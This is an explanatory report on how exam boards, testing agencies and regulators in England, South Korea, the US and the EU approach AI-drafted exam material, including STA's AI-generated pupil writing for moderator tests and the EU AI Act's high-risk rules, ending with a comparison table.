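In August 2023, the exam board AQA said it did not recommend using AI to mark high-stakes exams or create questions for them. Tes' *AI no good for high-stakes assessment, says exam board* (2023) reported AQA's response to a government consultation. Alex Scharaschkin, who led assessment research at AQA, said this was because AI could still be inaccurate or biased. He thought it could help teachers with informal quizzes, but that AI tools "will always need close human supervision".

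The research that Tes described was mostly about marking. AQA's researchers tried ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two other models on science papers and found that the models struggled to explain their marks. This is a serious problem in marking, because a student may challenge the result, but it matters less in drafting questions, because an expert can check a question without knowing how the model produced it. AQA was cautious about drafting because of factual errors and bias, which reviewers can look for.

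By 2026 AQA was testing AI-written questions in its GCSE biology trial. This is a change in what AQA was willing to investigate, but it doesn't contradict the 2023 advice, because a practice paper doesn't decide anyone's grade. The trial can supply evidence that AQA lacked in 2023, when it had to rely on what it knew about the general weaknesses of LLMs.

### AI-written pupils in a test for moderators

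The Standards and Testing Agency (STA), the government body that runs England's national primary school tests, has used AI-generated material in a test whose results count, although that test is for adults.

Teachers, not outside examiners, assess the writing of Year 6 pupils, who are aged 10 and 11. Local councils send moderators to check that teachers in different schools apply the same standards. Moderators must first pass one of three exercises in which they judge collections of pupils' writing. In the report's terms for exam questions, each collection is a passage, and the official judgement of its standard is the key.

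STA used to pay a supplier to find real pupils' work. It began looking for an alternative to save money and reduce the burden on schools, according to *AI questions to be trialled in SATs moderator tests*, which Schools Week published when the trial became public. *No Child Wrote This* (thomaster, 2026), a detailed blog post about the official documents, says that STA spent more than 18 months on research, including four research exercises, before using the new material. One of the three exercises in February 2026 consisted of this material.

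STA described its current method in an official transparency record on 10 August 2026. An experienced researcher gives GPT-5 the assessment framework and some Year 6 topics and genres, and asks for writing at a particular standard. Researchers edit the results heavily and review them. About 20 council moderation managers then check whether the writing seems authentic. *AI-created answers for SATs moderator tests save £95,000 a year* (Kenney, 2026) reports that annual costs will fall from more than £100,000 to less than £5,000.

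The saving may be smaller than it looks. As thomaster points out, the record doesn't show whether the lower figure includes staff time, and heavy editing takes a lot of it. Sarah Hannafin of the school leaders' union NAHT called even the full saving small compared with total spending on testing.

The main gain in quality for STA is control over the correct answer, because researchers can edit a fictional pupil's writing until it clearly meets every requirement for one standard. In 2022, fewer than half of moderators passed the first two exercises. STA attributed this partly to the difficulty of finding suitable work by real pupils, which could leave a collection between two standards.

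That control could also make the exercise less like the job. Hannafin warned that children's work is often not clear-cut, and that moderators need practice with borderline cases. A test made up only of clear-cut examples would be fairer to the people taking it, but leaving out one of the hardest parts of moderation would be a form of construct underrepresentation.

The writing may also represent too narrow a range of children. STA acknowledges that LLMs often leave out unusual vocabulary and sentence structures that neurodivergent pupils, or pupils whose first language isn't English, might use. It relies on human editing and review to correct this. But thomaster notes that the record lists impact assessments as "n/a", and that the February exercise included no pupil with a "particular weakness", a category moderators may meet in real schools.

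Hampshire council saw no noticeable effect on results, and Lancashire, which used only a few moderators, found no discrepancy with the traditional method. In Kent, only a third of the 24 moderators who completed the exercise passed, fewer than on the other exercises that year or comparable ones in earlier years. Experienced moderators there said the writing felt less authentic, with unusual patterns of errors and word choices. Kent did not conclude that the AI-generated material alone was responsible for the low pass rate.

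Kent's result is unlikely to be pure chance. In 2023, 62 percent of moderators nationally passed the third exercise. If each of Kent's 24 moderators had a 62 percent chance of passing, the probability of eight or fewer passes would be about 0.4 percent. But Kenney contacted the 15 largest councils, so an unusual result from one of them is less surprising. If all 15 had tested 24 moderators, the probability of at least one result as low as Kent's would be about 6 percent. The national pass rate for the February exercise would be much better evidence, but thomaster could not find it in any public document by 12 August 2026.

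In the exercise pack, STA told the people taking the test that an LLM had generated the writing, that experts had substantially edited it, that no Year 6 pupil had produced it, and that their results would still count. Such disclosure can affect the test. Moderators normally consider whether a pupil worked independently, and Kent's moderators found this harder to judge with AI-generated writing, although their instructions were to assume that the work was independent.

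The government's rules for pupils' work are much stricter. A school may face an investigation if it uses writing produced wholly or partly by an LLM as evidence of a child's standard. This is compatible with using AI writing to test moderators, because the test only has to show whether they apply the standard correctly, not what a pupil can do. STA still needs to show that people who judge edited AI writing well also judge children's writing well, which it could do by comparing moderators' results on both kinds of exercise. It plans to decide in spring 2027 whether to continue with the method after the 2027–28 school year.

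### South Korea's plan after a very hard exam

In South Korea, the pressure to use AI came from an English exam that was harder than intended. Only 3.11 percent of candidates reached the top grade in English in the 2026 university entrance exam, held in November 2025. That grade requires 90 marks out of 100 rather than a certain rank, so the paper's difficulty showed up as a drop in the number of top grades.

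The education ministry responded with a plan to generate English passages with AI for mock exams, followed by tools to predict difficulty and check for similarity to existing material. Generating passages could give exam setters more to choose from, but it wouldn't by itself show which passages students will find hard. Predicting difficulty addresses the failure more directly, but the evidence for it is weaker.

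Starting with mock exams is sensible because the ministry can compare predictions with real students' answers before relying on them. Students will have seen the mock exam passages, so the ministry can't reuse them in the entrance exam, but it can test the prediction method. It would also have to allow for differences in effort and preparation between a mock exam and the real one.

Security limits how South Korea can use these tools. The people who set the entrance exam work in isolation until students have taken it, so that nothing leaks. Sending draft passages to an outside company's LLM would undermine that isolation. A model running on computers inside the secure site would avoid the problem, though it might be weaker than the best commercial ones. Checking drafts for similarity to existing passages requires a large collection of commercial practice material, because a passage that resembles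 one in a popular workbook would favour students who had bought it. Staff can load that collection onto the same computers before the isolation begins.

### A test built around generation

Duolingo's English test depends on AI drafting, so the company doesn't treat it as an exception that needs permission. It has instead published its own responsible AI standards, which cover validity and reliability, fairness, privacy and security, and accountability and transparency. The standards apply to the whole test, including question writing, scoring and security.

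These standards cover more than human approval of each question. The fairness standard, for instance, also covers how different groups perform. The company tells candidates more than most exam bodies do, through its technical manual and free practice test.

The weakness is that Duolingo writes the standards, carries out the work and reports on its own compliance. Universities can refuse the scores, but they see only the evidence Duolingo chooses to publish. An outside auditor could examine the evidence it doesn't publish.

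### American state tests and licensing exams

In the United States, state education agencies usually buy their school tests from outside companies, so an agency may not know how its supplier uses AI unless the contract requires disclosure. In February 2026, the non-profit Center for Assessment published non-binding guidance for these agencies by Lorié and Dadey. Its central idea is that the threat to validity grows as people depend more on an AI system. An agency could use this idea to set its requirements, accepting a supplier's ordinary review when writers use an LLM to suggest topics, but asking for results from real students when the LLM writes whole questions that few people read closely.

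States also have to submit evidence about the technical quality of their tests for federal peer review. The evidence covers how they develop and select questions, whether or not they use AI. A state that can't explain how its supplier produced the questions would have trouble providing this evidence.

Licensing and certification bodies have mostly made their own arrangements, and their published studies show more of what they do than formal policies would. Organizers of the Swiss specialist exam capped the number of AI-drafted questions and had them reviewed blind. The internal auditors' exam used field tests, and Canada's medical licensing exam has used templates.

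Each safeguard protects against a different failure. A cap on AI-drafted questions limits the damage if many of them turn out to be bad, but it doesn't improve them. A field test can't replace an expert's check of the content. Board approval, which California now requires, keeps leaders informed but doesn't give reviewers more time.

### Professional guidelines and European law

The 2014 *Standards* shared by American testing organisations came out before LLMs could write usable questions. Much of their guidance still applies because it concerns evidence rather than the tool a developer uses. The International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers jointly issued guidelines on technology-based assessment in 2022, also before drafting with LLMs became common. Neither document is law, but a candidate who challenges an exam in court can point to a departure from accepted professional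 practice.

The EU AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It places heavier duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including requirements for risk management, documentation and human oversight. In education, it lists systems intended for four purposes:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person should receive
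- monitoring students for cheating during tests

A tool that only drafts questions for experts doesn't clearly do any of these things, because it helps to write the exam but doesn't evaluate students. Someone could argue that writing questions is part of evaluating learning outcomes, since a bad question can change a result. Even then, the Act exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task for an assessment and don't pose a significant risk, unless they profile individuals.

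The answer changes if the same system also marks students' responses or decides what a student should study next. For example, a program might write a new question for each student based on their earlier mistakes, mark the reply and give a final grade. The program as a whole evaluates learning outcomes, so its developer couldn't avoid the high-risk duties by describing the question-writing part separately. An exam board that buys a combined drafting and marking product therefore needs to look at everything the product is intended to do.

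Under the Act, these high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The proposal did not add question drafting to the Act's list of high-risk education uses.

### The approaches side by side

| | What it allows | Who approves | Evidence expected | What test takers learn |
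|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofqual, England | AI may help with drafting but may not be the sole marker | The exam board, with optional advice from Ofqual | Compliance with general rules on validity, bias and security | No specific duty to disclose drafting in the 2024 policy |
| STA, England | AI-generated writing in one of three moderator exercises | STA, after review by about 20 moderation managers | Research exercises and feedback, with no published pass rates | The exercise pack disclosed the use of AI |
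| South Korea | Planned AI-generated passages in mock exams | The education ministry | Students' results in mock exams could test the method | The ministry made its plan public |
| Duolingo | AI writes most of the wording | Duolingo's own experts | Its own standards, human review and DIF checks | Public manual and free practice test |
| Center for Assessment, US | Use of AI with safeguards | The state agency and its supplier | More support as dependence on AI grows | Up to each state |
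| California bar exam | AI drafting with permission | The State Bar's board | Expert review, with a common process for all questions planned | Candidates learned of the 2025 drafts after the exam |
| EU AI Act | Tools that only draft are probably not high-risk | No special approval for such tools | Heavier duties if the system also evaluates students | Depends on the system's use |
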